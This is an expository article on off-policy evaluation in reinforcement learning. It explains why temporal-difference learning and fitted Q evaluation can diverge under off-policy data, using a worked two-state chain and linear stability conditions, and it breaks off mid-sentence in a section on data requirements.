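# Bellman completeness, and why temporal-difference learning and fitted Q evaluation can diverge or settle on wrong values with off-policy data

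## Estimating a policy's value from data that another policy collected

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one decision rule, or policy, to estimate how well a different policy would do. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose effects may appear only much later. Two standard methods are temporal-difference learning (TD) and fitted Q evaluation (FQE). Both keep a running estimate of the long-run reward that follows each decision and correct it using the reward in the data plus the same estimate one step later. In large problems, the estimate has to come from a limited family of functions, and both methods can then diverge or settle on wrong values, even with unlimited data. Proofs that FQE works usually assume that this family has a property called Bellman completeness.

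### States, actions and the Q-function

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step a decision maker observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The process then moves to a next state $s'$ with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$, so the state must contain everything in the history that matters for the future. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, gives a reward $t$ steps ahead a weight of $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead has about a third of the weight of an immediate one.

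The Q-function of a policy is the expected discounted total after a given first action:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right],$$

where every action after the first follows $\pi$. Averaging $Q^\pi$ over the starting states, with $\pi$ choosing the first action as well, gives one number for the whole policy, and that number is usually what people want to know.

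Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a target policy from data collected by a behaviour policy. The data set consists of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, and the data distribution $\mu$ gives the frequency of each state-action pair in it.

Medicine supplies the clearest reason to want this. Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine to raise their blood pressure, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned a rule for this from the records of 3,608 patients in California. The state was a set of hourly measurements, for up to 120 hours, and the action was to start vasopressin or not. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, blood lactate, a score for organ failure and the norepinephrine dose, and $\gamma$ was 0.99. The rule differed a lot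 from practice: in three outside data sets it would have started the drug in 87% of patients, where clinicians had done so in 31%. Nobody had treated a patient by the rule, so its value had to come from records of what doctors did under their own judgement. (There is a separate worry, that doctors acted on things the records leave out. The mathematics below assumes this problem away.)

### Reweighting whole trajectories

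The most direct approach does without value functions. Importance sampling takes each recorded trajectory, adds up its discounted rewards, and multiplies the sum by the ratio of the trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. The unknown transition probabilities cancel, which leaves a product of action probabilities over the $H$ steps:

$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

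The average of the weighted sums is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value, as long as the behaviour policy has some chance of taking each action that the target policy would take. This estimate requires no assumption about the shape of the Q-function.

Multiplying the probability ratios across steps can give a trajectory's weight a very large variance. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an example with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy chooses between the actions with equal probability and the target policy always takes the first. A trajectory of $H$ steps then has weight $2^H$ with probability $2^{-H}$, and weight zero otherwise. At $H = 20$, only about one trajectory in a million has a nonzero weight, and the variance of the weight is $2^{20} - 1$. Yet the problem is trivial, since a few dozen rows of data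 would show each action's reward.

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that the pattern in this extreme example is general. If the chain of states under the behaviour policy settles into a long-run distribution in a well-behaved way, and the logarithms of the one-step ratios are bounded, then beyond some horizon the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially with the number of steps. This happens because almost every trajectory's weight shrinks towards zero, at a rate of roughly $e^{-cH}$, where $c$ measures the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. The estimate is still correct on average only because a few very rare trajectories have enormous weights, and a realistic data set will probably contain none of them.

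The effect appears in hospital data even at fairly short horizons. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used data from 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with 25 possible treatments every four hours and at most 20 decisions per patient. When the target policy is deterministic, a patient's whole history counts only if the doctors' choices matched the policy at every step, which happened for few patients. The true value had to lie between −100 and 100, but the plain estimates spread over a range many orders of magnitude wider.

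Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns but adds some bias. Using this weighted estimate, Kalimouttou and colleagues found that the learned rule beat the clinicians by 31 units of reward across all their validation data, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. On the 628 patients held out from the original hospitals, the difference was 15 and the interval ran from −48 to 129, so the rule could be much worse or much better than the clinicians. Normalising helps, but it can't make up for a lack of matching histories. Gottesman and colleagues treated an extreme unweighted estimate as a reason to distrust the weighted one too.

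*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named the problem and proposed weighting each step by the ratio of how often the two policies visit it, which avoids multiplying ratios over time. Liu and colleagues found that, if the ratios are bounded, the variance grows only with the square of the horizon. That result assumes the visitation ratios are known, but in practice they have to be estimated from the same data. The alternative is to learn the Q-function. Exponentially many trajectories pass through the same states, but a Q-function needs to record only the expected return from each state and action.

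### The Bellman operator

Learning $Q^\pi$ rests on a consistency property. The value of a state-action pair equals its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next pair. The Bellman operator $T$ turns this property into an update that applies to any estimate $f$:

$$(Tf)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[f(s',a') \mid s,a\right].$$

The average is over the next state $s'$, which has probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and over the next action $a'$, which the target policy chooses in $s'$ regardless of which action the behaviour policy took. The true Q-function satisfies $TQ^\pi = Q^\pi$.

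It is also the only function that does, and repeated application of $T$ finds it from any starting point. To see this, measure the distance between two estimates by their largest disagreement anywhere, $\|f-g\|_\infty = \max_{s,a} |f(s,a) - g(s,a)|$, known as the sup-norm distance. The rewards cancel, and an average cannot exceed a maximum:

$$|(Tf)(s,a) - (Tg)(s,a)| = \gamma\, \big|\mathbb{E}[f(s',a') - g(s',a')]\big| \le \gamma\, \|f-g\|_\infty \quad \text{for every } (s,a),$$

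$$\text{so}\quad \|Tf - Tg\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|f-g\|_\infty, \quad\text{and}\quad \|T^k f_0 - Q^\pi\|_\infty \le \gamma^k\, \|f_0 - Q^\pi\|_\infty.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 applications of the exact operator cut the worst error to less than a hundredth of its initial value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the vasopressin study, this takes 459 applications. Convergence is certain in both cases and does not depend on the behaviour policy, because the exact operator applies the same update to every state-action pair.

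### Function classes, realizability and coverage

Applying $T$ exactly is impossible in a large problem because the transition probabilities are unknown and there are too many states to store a separate number for each. Methods therefore use data to fit estimates from a function class $\mathcal{F}$, such as the functions that a given neural network can compute.

Most of the exact theory concerns linear classes. Each state-action pair has a vector of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$, fixed in advance, and the estimate is a weighted sum of them, $f(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta$. Learning means choosing the weights $\theta$. A table with one entry per pair is the special case in which every pair has its own feature.

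Realizability is the assumption that $Q^\pi$ lies in $\mathcal{F}$. For linear features, it means that some $\theta^\star$ satisfies $Q^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta^\star$ for every state and action. This constrains only the long-run values. The expected rewards need not be linear in the same features, as Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation*. In ordinary regression, realizability and enough data are usually sufficient for an accurate estimate, but temporal-difference learning and fitted Q evaluation can still fail under these conditions when the data are off-policy.

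The data must also include what the target policy does. The weakest form of this requirement, coverage, is that $\mu(s,a) > 0$ for every pair that the target policy would visit. Error bounds need a number, so they use the target policy's occupancy $d^\pi$, the discounted distribution of the pairs it visits:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The usual measure of coverage is the largest value of $d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, which many papers call the concentrability coefficient. In the coin-tossing example it equals 2 at any horizon, because the target policy always takes an action that makes up half the data. The trajectory weight in the same example reached $2^H$, and value functions are attractive because they avoid this exponential growth.

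Linear features allow a less strict measure of the mismatch between the data and the target policy. It is the largest ratio, over directions $u$ in feature space, of the average of $(u^\top\phi)^2$ under the target policy's occupancy to its average under the data. This ratio can be finite even where the ratio of the distributions is infinite, because data on one state also provide information about other states with similar features.

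Data are on-policy when $\mu$ is the target policy's long-run distribution, so that one more step under the target policy leaves $\mu$ unchanged. Data that cover everything the target policy visits can still be off-policy, because their proportions can be quite different from the target policy's.

### TD, FQE and LSTD in one notation

For a given $f$, $Tf$ is the conditional mean of $r + \gamma f(s',a')$ given $(s,a)$. Least-squares regression estimates conditional means, so a method can approximate the Bellman operator by regressing these targets on the features. Recorded transitions are enough because the target policy is known and the method can draw $a'$ from it in each recorded $s'$.

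Write $\phi$ for the features of the present pair $(s,a)$ and $\phi'$ for those of the next pair $(s',a')$. Four averages, all with $(s,a)$ drawn from $\mu$, describe everything that the linear methods use:

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top], \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi'^\top], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[\phi\, r], \qquad A = \Sigma - \gamma C.$$

$\Sigma$ is the uncentred feature covariance (the means are not subtracted), and $C$ is the cross-covariance of current and next features. The formulas below use exact averages, as if the data were unlimited, and assume that $\Sigma$ is invertible, which means that no feature is a linear combination of the others on the data.

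TD takes a small step after each transition. It computes the gap between the target and the current estimate, and moves $\theta$ along the present features in proportion to it: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\phi\,(r + \gamma\phi'^\top\theta - \phi^\top\theta)$, with step size $\alpha$. The target contains $\theta$ too, but TD treats it as a fixed number and does not differentiate it. Averaging over the data gives

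$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(b - A\theta).$$

FQE solves a complete regression each round. It computes all targets from the old parameters, then looks for the new $\theta$ that minimises the average of $(\phi^\top\theta - r - \gamma\phi'^\top\theta_{\text{old}})^2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $\Sigma\theta = b + \gamma C\theta_{\text{old}}$, so the round is

$$\theta \leftarrow \Sigma^{-1}(b + \gamma C\theta).$$

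Many papers call this procedure fitted Q-iteration. The name also covers a version used to find the best policy rather than to evaluate a given one. Jamieson's *Fitted Q-Iteration* presents that version, in which the target takes the maximum over next actions.

The third method, least-squares temporal difference (LSTD), does not iterate. It solves

$$A\theta = b$$

directly. A $\theta$ that satisfies this equation is exactly one that neither TD nor FQE would change, and the function it represents is the TD fixed point. Under realizability $\theta^\star$ is a solution: multiply the equation $Q^\pi = TQ^\pi$ by $\phi$, average over the data, and $\Sigma\theta^\star = b + \gamma C\theta^\star$ comes out. If $A$ is invertible there is no other.

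So the methods try to solve the same equation but use different updates. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) shows that an FQE round is the same as $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \Sigma^{-1}(b - A\theta)$, which is the TD step with the matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ in place of the number $\alpha$. Using a target network, familiar from deep reinforcement learning, gives a method between the two. It freezes a copy of the parameters, takes one or more gradient steps towards targets computed from that copy, and then refreshes the copy. With one step per refresh, this is TD. As the number of steps grows, with a small enough step size, the update approaches FQE.

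### A chain with two states

We can follow all of this by hand in a problem with a single parameter, $\theta$. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) adapts the version used here from an older example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The problem has two states, and in each the action "left" leads to state 1 and "right" leads to state 2. All rewards are zero and $\gamma = 0.9$. The target policy always goes right, so from either state it moves to state 2 and stays there. The single feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the estimated values are $\theta$ and $2\theta$.

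Let the behaviour policy go left with probability $p$ in both states, with $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. It then spends a share $p$ of its time in state 1. Only the transitions to the right tell us anything about the target policy, and a share $p$ of those also starts in state 1. In each of them the next feature is 2, so

$$\Sigma = p\cdot 1^2 + (1-p)\cdot 2^2 = 4 - 3p,$$

$$C = p\cdot 1\cdot 2 + (1-p)\cdot 2\cdot 2 = 4 - 2p,$$

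with $b = 0$ and $A = \Sigma - 0.9\,C = 0.4 - 1.2p$. Sutton and colleagues treated the case of equal shares, $p = 0.5$, and their $A = -0.2$ agrees with the formula.

Coverage is good in that case. A target policy that starts in state 1 has an occupancy of 0.1 there and 0.9 in state 2, compared with 0.5 in each state in the data, so the largest ratio is 1.8. The true value is zero in both states, and $\theta = 0$ represents it exactly. TD and FQE may still fail to find $\theta = 0$, even with unlimited data and only one parameter to learn.

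## How regression under the data distribution undoes the contraction

With unlimited data, a round of FQE applies the exact Bellman operator to the current estimate $f$, then replaces $Tf$ with the member of the function class that fits it best. The replacement matters because $Tf$ can lie outside the class even when $f$ and the true value function are both in it. In the two-state chain, every function in the class has the values $\theta$ and $2\theta$. Both states lead to state 2, so $Tf$ equals $0.9 \cdot 2\theta = 1.8\theta$ in both. The only function in the class with equal values in the two states is zero, so when $\theta \neq 0$ the regression can't fit both states exactly, and the data distribution determines how much error remains in each.

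### Two steps that shrink different distances

Least squares measures the size of a function by its $\mu$-norm,

$$\|f\|_\mu = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[f(s,a)^2\right]},$$

so an error at a state-action pair counts in proportion to that pair's share of the data. Write $\Pi g$ for the function in the class that is closest to $g$ in this norm, the projection of $g$. Random rewards and next states add the same amount to every candidate's average squared error, so with unlimited data they do not affect which candidate fits best. FQE therefore iterates the projected Bellman operator:

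$$f_{k+1} = \Pi\, T f_k.$$

For a linear class, the residual $g - \Pi g$ is orthogonal to every member of the class, in the sense that their product averages to zero under $\mu$. If it were not, a small change to the fit would reduce the error. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

$$\|g\|_\mu^2 = \|\Pi g\|_\mu^2 + \|g - \Pi g\|_\mu^2 \ge \|\Pi g\|_\mu^2.$$

Since $\Pi$ is linear, the same inequality holds for the difference between two functions, and projection never moves them further apart in the $\mu$-norm.

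The Bellman operator multiplies sup-norm distances by at most $\gamma$, and the projection never expands $\mu$-norm distances. Applying one after the other is not guaranteed to be a contraction in either norm, because the operator can expand $\mu$-norm distances and the projection can expand sup-norm distances. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace the instability of FQE to this mismatch between norms.

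One round on the chain shows both expansions. Each state supplies half the data ($p = 0.5$), and $\theta$ starts at 1. The true values are zero, so the estimates equal the errors.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Sup norm of error | $\mu$-norm of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start ($\theta = 1$) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| After the Bellman operator | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| After the regression ($\theta = 1.08$) | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.71 |

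In the sup norm, the operator multiplies the error by 0.9 and the regression multiplies it by 1.2. In the $\mu$-norm, the operator multiplies it by 1.14 and the regression by 0.95. The product is 1.08 either way, so the round has made the estimate worse. The regression extrapolated to a value of 2.16 at state 2, although every target in the data was 1.8. It raised $\theta$ to bring state 1 closer to its target, and this raised the value of state 2 by twice as much.

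### Why on-policy data prevent this

The trouble disappears if the operator contracts in the same norm that the regression uses. This happens with on-policy data, because $\mu$ is then stationary: the next pair follows $\mu$ whenever the present pair does. To prove it, take two functions $f$ and $g$ and let $h = f - g$. The rewards cancel, and

$$
\begin{aligned}
\|Tf - Tg\|_\mu^2 &= \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[h(s',a') \mid s,a]\big)^2\Big] \\
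&\le \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[h(s',a')^2 \mid s,a\big]\Big] \\
&= \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[h(s,a)^2\big] = \gamma^2\, \|f - g\|_\mu^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The inequality is Jensen's (the square of an average is at most the average of the squares). The last line uses stationarity, which lets us replace the next pair with the present one. The operator therefore multiplies $\mu$-distances by at most $\gamma$, and the projection does not increase them, so the combination is a $\gamma$-contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and FQE converges to it geometrically from any starting point.

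Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, used this inequality to prove that TD with linear features and suitably decreasing step sizes converges with probability one. The central fact in their proof is that the average step moves the parameters towards the fixed point, which follows from the contraction. They also needed much more mathematics, because TD takes small, noisy steps along a single trajectory.

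With off-policy data, the first two lines of the calculation still hold, but the replacement in the last line fails. Let $\mu^+$ be the distribution of the next pair when the present pair comes from the data. Off-policy, all we get is

$$\|Tf - Tg\|_\mu \le \gamma\, \|f - g\|_{\mu^+}.$$

The left side measures error at the state-action pairs in the data, and the right side measures it at the pairs the target policy reaches next. If $\mu^+$ puts a lot of weight on pairs that are rare in $\mu$, an error that is small in the $\mu$-norm can be large in the $\mu^+$-norm, and the operator copies that large error back to the pairs that are common in $\mu$.

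The contraction argument holds only when the mismatch is small. If $\mu^+(s,a) \le \kappa\,\mu(s,a)$ for every pair, the operator's factor in the $\mu$-norm is at most $\gamma\sqrt{\kappa}$, and this bound is below 1 only if $\kappa < 1/\gamma^2$. So $\kappa$ must be below about 1.23 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 1.02 at $\gamma = 0.99$. This is much stricter than coverage, where a ratio of 2 or even 20 is usually acceptable. The condition does hold when $\mu$ is the target policy's own discounted occupancy, because $\kappa$ is then at most $1/\gamma$ and the factor at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$. Van der Laan and Kallus use this fact to design a reweighted version of FQE.

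If we instead measure errors in the norm of the target policy's stationary distribution, the operator always contracts. But the regression, which is an orthogonal projection in the $\mu$-norm, is oblique in this norm, and an oblique projection can enlarge an error by more than the operator shrank it.

### How the error grows on the two-state chain

For a general share $p$ of data at state 1, the averages from the previous section give the FQE round as

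$$\theta \leftarrow \frac{0.9\,C}{\Sigma}\,\theta, \qquad \frac{0.9\,C}{\Sigma} = \frac{0.9\,(4 - 2p)}{4 - 3p}.$$

The multiplier is 0.9 at $p = 0$, where all the data come from state 2. It rises to 1 at $p = 1/3$ and 1.08 at $p = 1/2$, and approaches 1.8 as $p$ approaches 1. At $p = 1/2$, a hundred rounds multiply the error by about 2,200, whereas a hundred applications of the exact operator would divide it by about 38,000.

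The threshold is one third because samples at the two states change $\theta$ in opposite directions and by different amounts. Suppose $\theta$ is positive. The target in both states is $1.8\theta$. The estimate at state 1 is only $\theta$, so each sample there raises $\theta$ in proportion to the error times the feature, $0.8\theta \times 1 = 0.8\theta$. The estimate at state 2 is $2\theta$, so each sample there lowers $\theta$ in proportion to $0.2\theta \times 2 = 0.4\theta$. It therefore takes two samples at state 2 to cancel one at state 1, and $\theta$ grows if fewer than two thirds of the samples come from state 2.

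The same forces govern TD, whose average step adds $\alpha(1.2p - 0.4)\theta$ to $\theta$. Above $p = 1/3$ this has the same sign as $\theta$, so the parameter moves away from zero at any positive step size. A smaller step only makes it diverge more slowly. (With several parameters, TD and FQE need not fail under the same conditions.)

FQE can converge even when the operator expands the error in the $\mu$-norm, because the projection may remove enough of it. At $p = 0.3$, the operator stretches the error by about 2% in the $\mu$-norm, but the whole round multiplies it by 0.987, so FQE converges slowly. The sufficient condition from the proof, $\gamma\sqrt{\kappa} < 1$, holds for the chain only up to $p = 0.19$. The proof therefore shows where the guarantee is lost, but FQE diverges less often than failures of this condition would suggest.

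With a longer horizon, FQE diverges on this chain at a much smaller $p$. For a general discount factor, it diverges when $p$ exceeds $4(1-\gamma)/(3-2\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this threshold is about 4%, because the estimate at state 2 is then only 1% above its target and each sample there corrects it very little.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) used essentially this example in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* to show that least-squares value iteration can fail. Their chain has the same features and zero costs, and state 2 leads only to itself. They weighted both states equally and found $\theta \leftarrow \tfrac{6}{5}\gamma\theta$, which diverges for every $\gamma$ above $5/6$. Some later versions add a small chance of termination at state 2, which lowers the multiplier slightly. An earlier example by Bertsekas had shown such a method converging to a poor estimate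 when a good one was available. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example, the method diverges even though the class contains the exact answer. Jiang and Xie attribute this to FQE solving a sequence of regressions, each with its own target. Realizability ensures that the class contains the final answer, but the intermediate targets may lie outside it.

The TD fixed point is correct in this example. At $p = 1/2$, LSTD finds it directly by solving $-0.2\,\theta = 0$, while TD and FQE move away from it. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives a nearly identical example, a chain with features 1 and 3 and $\gamma = 0.99$. Its fixed-point equation has a unique solution, but each iteration multiplies the distance from that solution by 1.188.

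### Data from the target policy can still be off-policy

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original chain involves no decisions, so the behaviour policy can't differ from the target policy. The mismatch comes entirely from weighting the two states equally, when a long run of the chain would spend nearly all its time in state 2. The convergence proof requires the states to be weighted by the stationary distribution, and choosing every action with the target policy doesn't guarantee that.

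This can matter in practice when data come in short episodes. Suppose the target policy itself collects the data on the chain, each episode starts in state 1, and recording stops after $n$ steps. One step in $n$ then starts in state 1, so $p = 1/n$. FQE diverges with $n = 2$. The error stays constant with $n = 3$ and shrinks with $n = 4$ or more. Longer recording helps because each visit to state 1 is then followed by more visits to state 2, which supply the correction.

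No sampling distribution is safe by default, not even one that samples all states equally. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that for any sampling distribution over two or more states, there are a Markov chain, a discount factor below 1 and a single feature for which TD diverges. All rewards in their construction are zero, so the class again contains the true value function. Whether a distribution is safe depends on the dynamics, which are usually unknown. They concluded that the practical way to sample states at the right frequencies is to follow the process itself, in simulation or in reality, but off-policy evaluation is meant for cases where the target policy can't be followed this way.

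### The deadly triad

Researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data the deadly triad. Bootstrapping means using current estimates in the targets in place of complete observed returns. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* give the rule of thumb that any two of the three are fine together. They also state that divergence does not require sampling error, exploration, a changing policy or a nonlinear function class, all of which are absent from the two-state chain.

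Removing any one element makes the chain converge. Without function approximation, each state has its own parameter, and the regression reproduces the targets exactly for any $p$ between 0 and 1. The estimates $(v_1, v_2)$ become $(0.9v_2, 0.9v_2)$ after one round, and all errors shrink by a factor of 0.9 in each later round. The chain also converges if the two states share a single value $v$, because each round takes $v$ to $0.9v$. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in a 1996 paper that a version of value iteration converges whenever the function class gives each group of states one common value. Fitting such a class averages the targets within each group, so no fitted value can exceed the largest target. The regression on the features 1 and 2, by contrast, produced a fitted value of 2.16 from targets of 1.8.

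Without bootstrapping, the method regresses on complete returns. These are all zero on the chain, so the first fit gives $\theta = 0$ and no iteration is needed. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy observed in 1997 that learning from complete returns is gradient descent on the distance to the true value function, which is a fixed target. The data distribution then does much less harm, because changing it only changes which errors count most. With bootstrapping, each step is also a gradient step on a squared error, but the target changes whenever the parameters do.

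Without bootstrapping, off-policy evaluation relies on importance sampling, whose variance grows exponentially with the horizon. A compromise is to use $n$ observed rewards before bootstrapping from the current estimate. Lim and Lee proved that the projected operator becomes a contraction once $n$ is large enough. On the chain with equal shares, the multiplier is $1.2 \cdot 0.9^n$, which falls below 1 at $n = 2$, where it is 0.972.

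With on-policy data, nearly all samples come from state 2 and the multiplier is close to 0.9. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the data distribution to explain why the backgammon program TD-Gammon succeeded with bootstrapping and function approximation, while the same combination diverged on a small problem that Baird published in 1995. TD-Gammon learned from games played by the policy it was evaluating, whereas Baird sampled the states uniformly.

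However, the rule that any two elements are safe together is reliable only for well-behaved function classes. The projection argument works for linear classes and, as Van der Laan and Kallus note, for closed convex ones. In 1997, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed an on-policy problem with three states, zero costs and a nonlinear class in which TD diverges. The functions in the class form a curve that spirals outwards in a plane as its single parameter grows. The Bellman operator moves a function on the curve closer to zero but also rotates it, and the nearest point of the spiral at the new angle is further out than the starting point. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the example "somewhat contrived" and left open whether the same thing could happen with neural networks.

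## Exact convergence conditions for TD, FQE and LSTD with linear features

With linear features, we can say exactly when each method finds the true value function. The answer depends only on the matrices $\Sigma$ and $C$ and the discount factor. Suppose that the class contains the true value function, with parameters $\theta^\star$, and that $\Sigma$ is invertible. Then $b = A\theta^\star$, and subtracting $\theta^\star$ from both sides of each update leaves a rule for the error $e = \theta - \theta^\star$:

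$$\text{FQE:}\quad e \leftarrow \gamma\Sigma^{-1}C\,e, \qquad\qquad \text{TD:}\quad e \leftarrow (I - \alpha A)\,e.$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ of a matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, real or complex. Repeated multiplication by the matrix takes every vector to zero exactly when $\rho < 1$. FQE therefore converges to $\theta^\star$ from every starting point exactly when $\rho(\gamma\Sigma^{-1}C) < 1$, a condition that Perdomo and colleagues call stability.

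For TD, each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$ gives an eigenvalue $1 - \alpha\lambda$ of the update, and

$$|1-\alpha\lambda|^2 = 1 - 2\alpha\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda) + \alpha^2|\lambda|^2.$$

This is below 1 when $0 < \alpha < 2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)/|\lambda|^2$, and such an $\alpha$ exists only if $\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)$ is positive. So expected TD, which replaces each noisy update with its average, converges for small enough step sizes exactly when every eigenvalue of $A$ has a positive real part. Wu and colleagues prove that the step sizes for which it converges form an interval starting at zero, so reducing a step size that works never causes divergence.

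On-policy data always meet TD's condition. If $f$ is the function with parameters $\theta$ and $f'$ is its value at the next state–action pair, then $\theta^\top A\theta = \mathbb{E}[f^2] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[ff']$. The on-policy distribution is stationary, so $f$ and $f'$ have the same mean square, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\theta^\top A\theta \ge (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[f^2] > 0$. Every eigenvalue of $A$ therefore has a positive real part.

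For off-policy data, *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) gives a simpler sufficient condition, $\gamma < 2/(c+1)$, where the off-policy and on-policy weights of any possible transition differ by at most a factor of $c$. The condition allows a factor of about 1.22 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and only 1.02 at $\gamma = 0.99$. It is about as strict as the contraction condition in the previous section, and TD often converges even when it doesn't hold.

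LSTD requires only that $A$ be invertible. The conditions for TD and FQE both imply this, because if $A$ were singular, some nonzero error $e$ would satisfy $Ae = 0$, and neither method would ever reduce it.

With one parameter, all these matrices are numbers. Each FQE round multiplies the error by $m = \gamma C/\Sigma$. Then $A = \Sigma(1-m)$, and $m$ determines how each method behaves.

| FQE multiplier $m$ | FQE | TD with small steps | LSTD |
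|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | Diverges | Converges | Correct |
| Between −1 and 1 | Converges | Converges | Correct |
| Exactly 1 | Never moves | Never moves | No unique solution |
| Above 1 | Diverges | Diverges | Correct |

The two-state chain with equal shares has $m = 1.08$, so only LSTD works there. (With two or more parameters, FQE can also converge where TD diverges.)

### Overshooting the answer

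A small change to the two-state chain gives a case where TD converges and FQE diverges. Let the features be $1$ and $-2$ instead of $1$ and $2$, put a share $p = 0.95$ of the data at state 1, and leave the rest unchanged. Then

$$\Sigma = 0.95\cdot 1 + 0.05\cdot 4 = 1.15, \qquad C = 0.95\cdot(-2) + 0.05\cdot 4 = -1.7,$$

so $m = 0.9\cdot(-1.7)/1.15 = -1.33$ and $A = 1.15 + 1.53 = 2.68$.

If $\theta = 1$, the estimated values are 1 and −2, and the target in both states is −1.8. State 1 supplies nearly all the data, so the FQE regression moves that state's value most of the way to the target, giving $\theta = -1.33$. The correct answer is $\theta = 0$, so FQE moves in the right direction but too far. The next round overshoots in the other direction, and the error again grows by a third. TD moves in the same direction as FQE but recomputes the target after each small step. As $\theta$ falls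 towards zero, the target rises towards zero, and TD converges for any step size below $2/2.68 \approx 0.75$.

This can happen even when all features are positive, as in an example from Wu and colleagues with three state-action pairs, two features and $\gamma = 0.8$. The eigenvalues of $A$ are about 0.094 and 0.010, so TD converges, but $\gamma\Sigma^{-1}C$ has an eigenvalue of −1.011. One combination of the two parameters therefore flips sign and grows by about 1% in each FQE round.

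### FQE as a power series

Starting from $\theta = 0$, the first FQE round fits the rewards and each later round adds one more step of the future. After $T$ rounds the parameters are

$$\theta_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} (\gamma\Sigma^{-1}C)^k\, \Sigma^{-1}b.$$

Under stability this geometric series converges to $(I - \gamma\Sigma^{-1}C)^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}b$, which equals $A^{-1}b$, the LSTD solution. Without stability the inverse may still exist, but the series does not converge to it. On the two-state chain with equal shares, FQE computes the sum $1 + 1.08 + 1.08^2 + \cdots$, which grows without limit, while LSTD uses $1/(1-1.08) = -12.5$. This value is right because it solves the fixed-point equation, which does not require the series to converge.

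The rewards on the chain are zero, so FQE would stay at the correct answer if it started there and had unlimited data, but noise in the rewards is enough to move it away. Suppose each reward is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the data contain 5,000 transitions from each state. The transitions are deterministic, so $\Sigma$ and $C$ are exact and only $b$ has an error, typically about 0.016. LSTD divides that error by $-0.2$, so its $\theta$ is off by about 0.08. If FQE starts at the correct answer, its $\theta$ is typically off by about 174 after 100 rounds.

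Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They consider an idealised FQE that is given $\Sigma$ and $C$ exactly and has random errors only in $b$. If $\gamma\Sigma^{-1}C$ has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ outside the unit circle, the variance of the estimate grows at least as fast as $|\lambda|^{2T}$, up to a constant factor. More data reduces the initial error but not the growth rate.

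Perdomo and colleagues argue that a ridge penalty on large parameters does not remove the need for stability, because a penalty that vanishes as the data grow eventually allows the same blow-up, and a constant one adds bias. The bias can be severe. On the chain with equal shares, adding $\eta\theta^2$ to the regression loss changes the multiplier to $2.7/(2.5+\eta)$, so FQE converges once $\eta$ exceeds 0.2. But it converges to $b/(\eta - 0.2)$, whereas the true parameter is $b/(-0.2)$. Unless the true parameter is zero, every penalty large enough to make FQE converge gives an estimate with the wrong sign.

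### How much data a stable FQE needs

Stability ensures that errors vanish eventually, but they can grow a lot first. To measure this, Perdomo and colleagues work with the matrix

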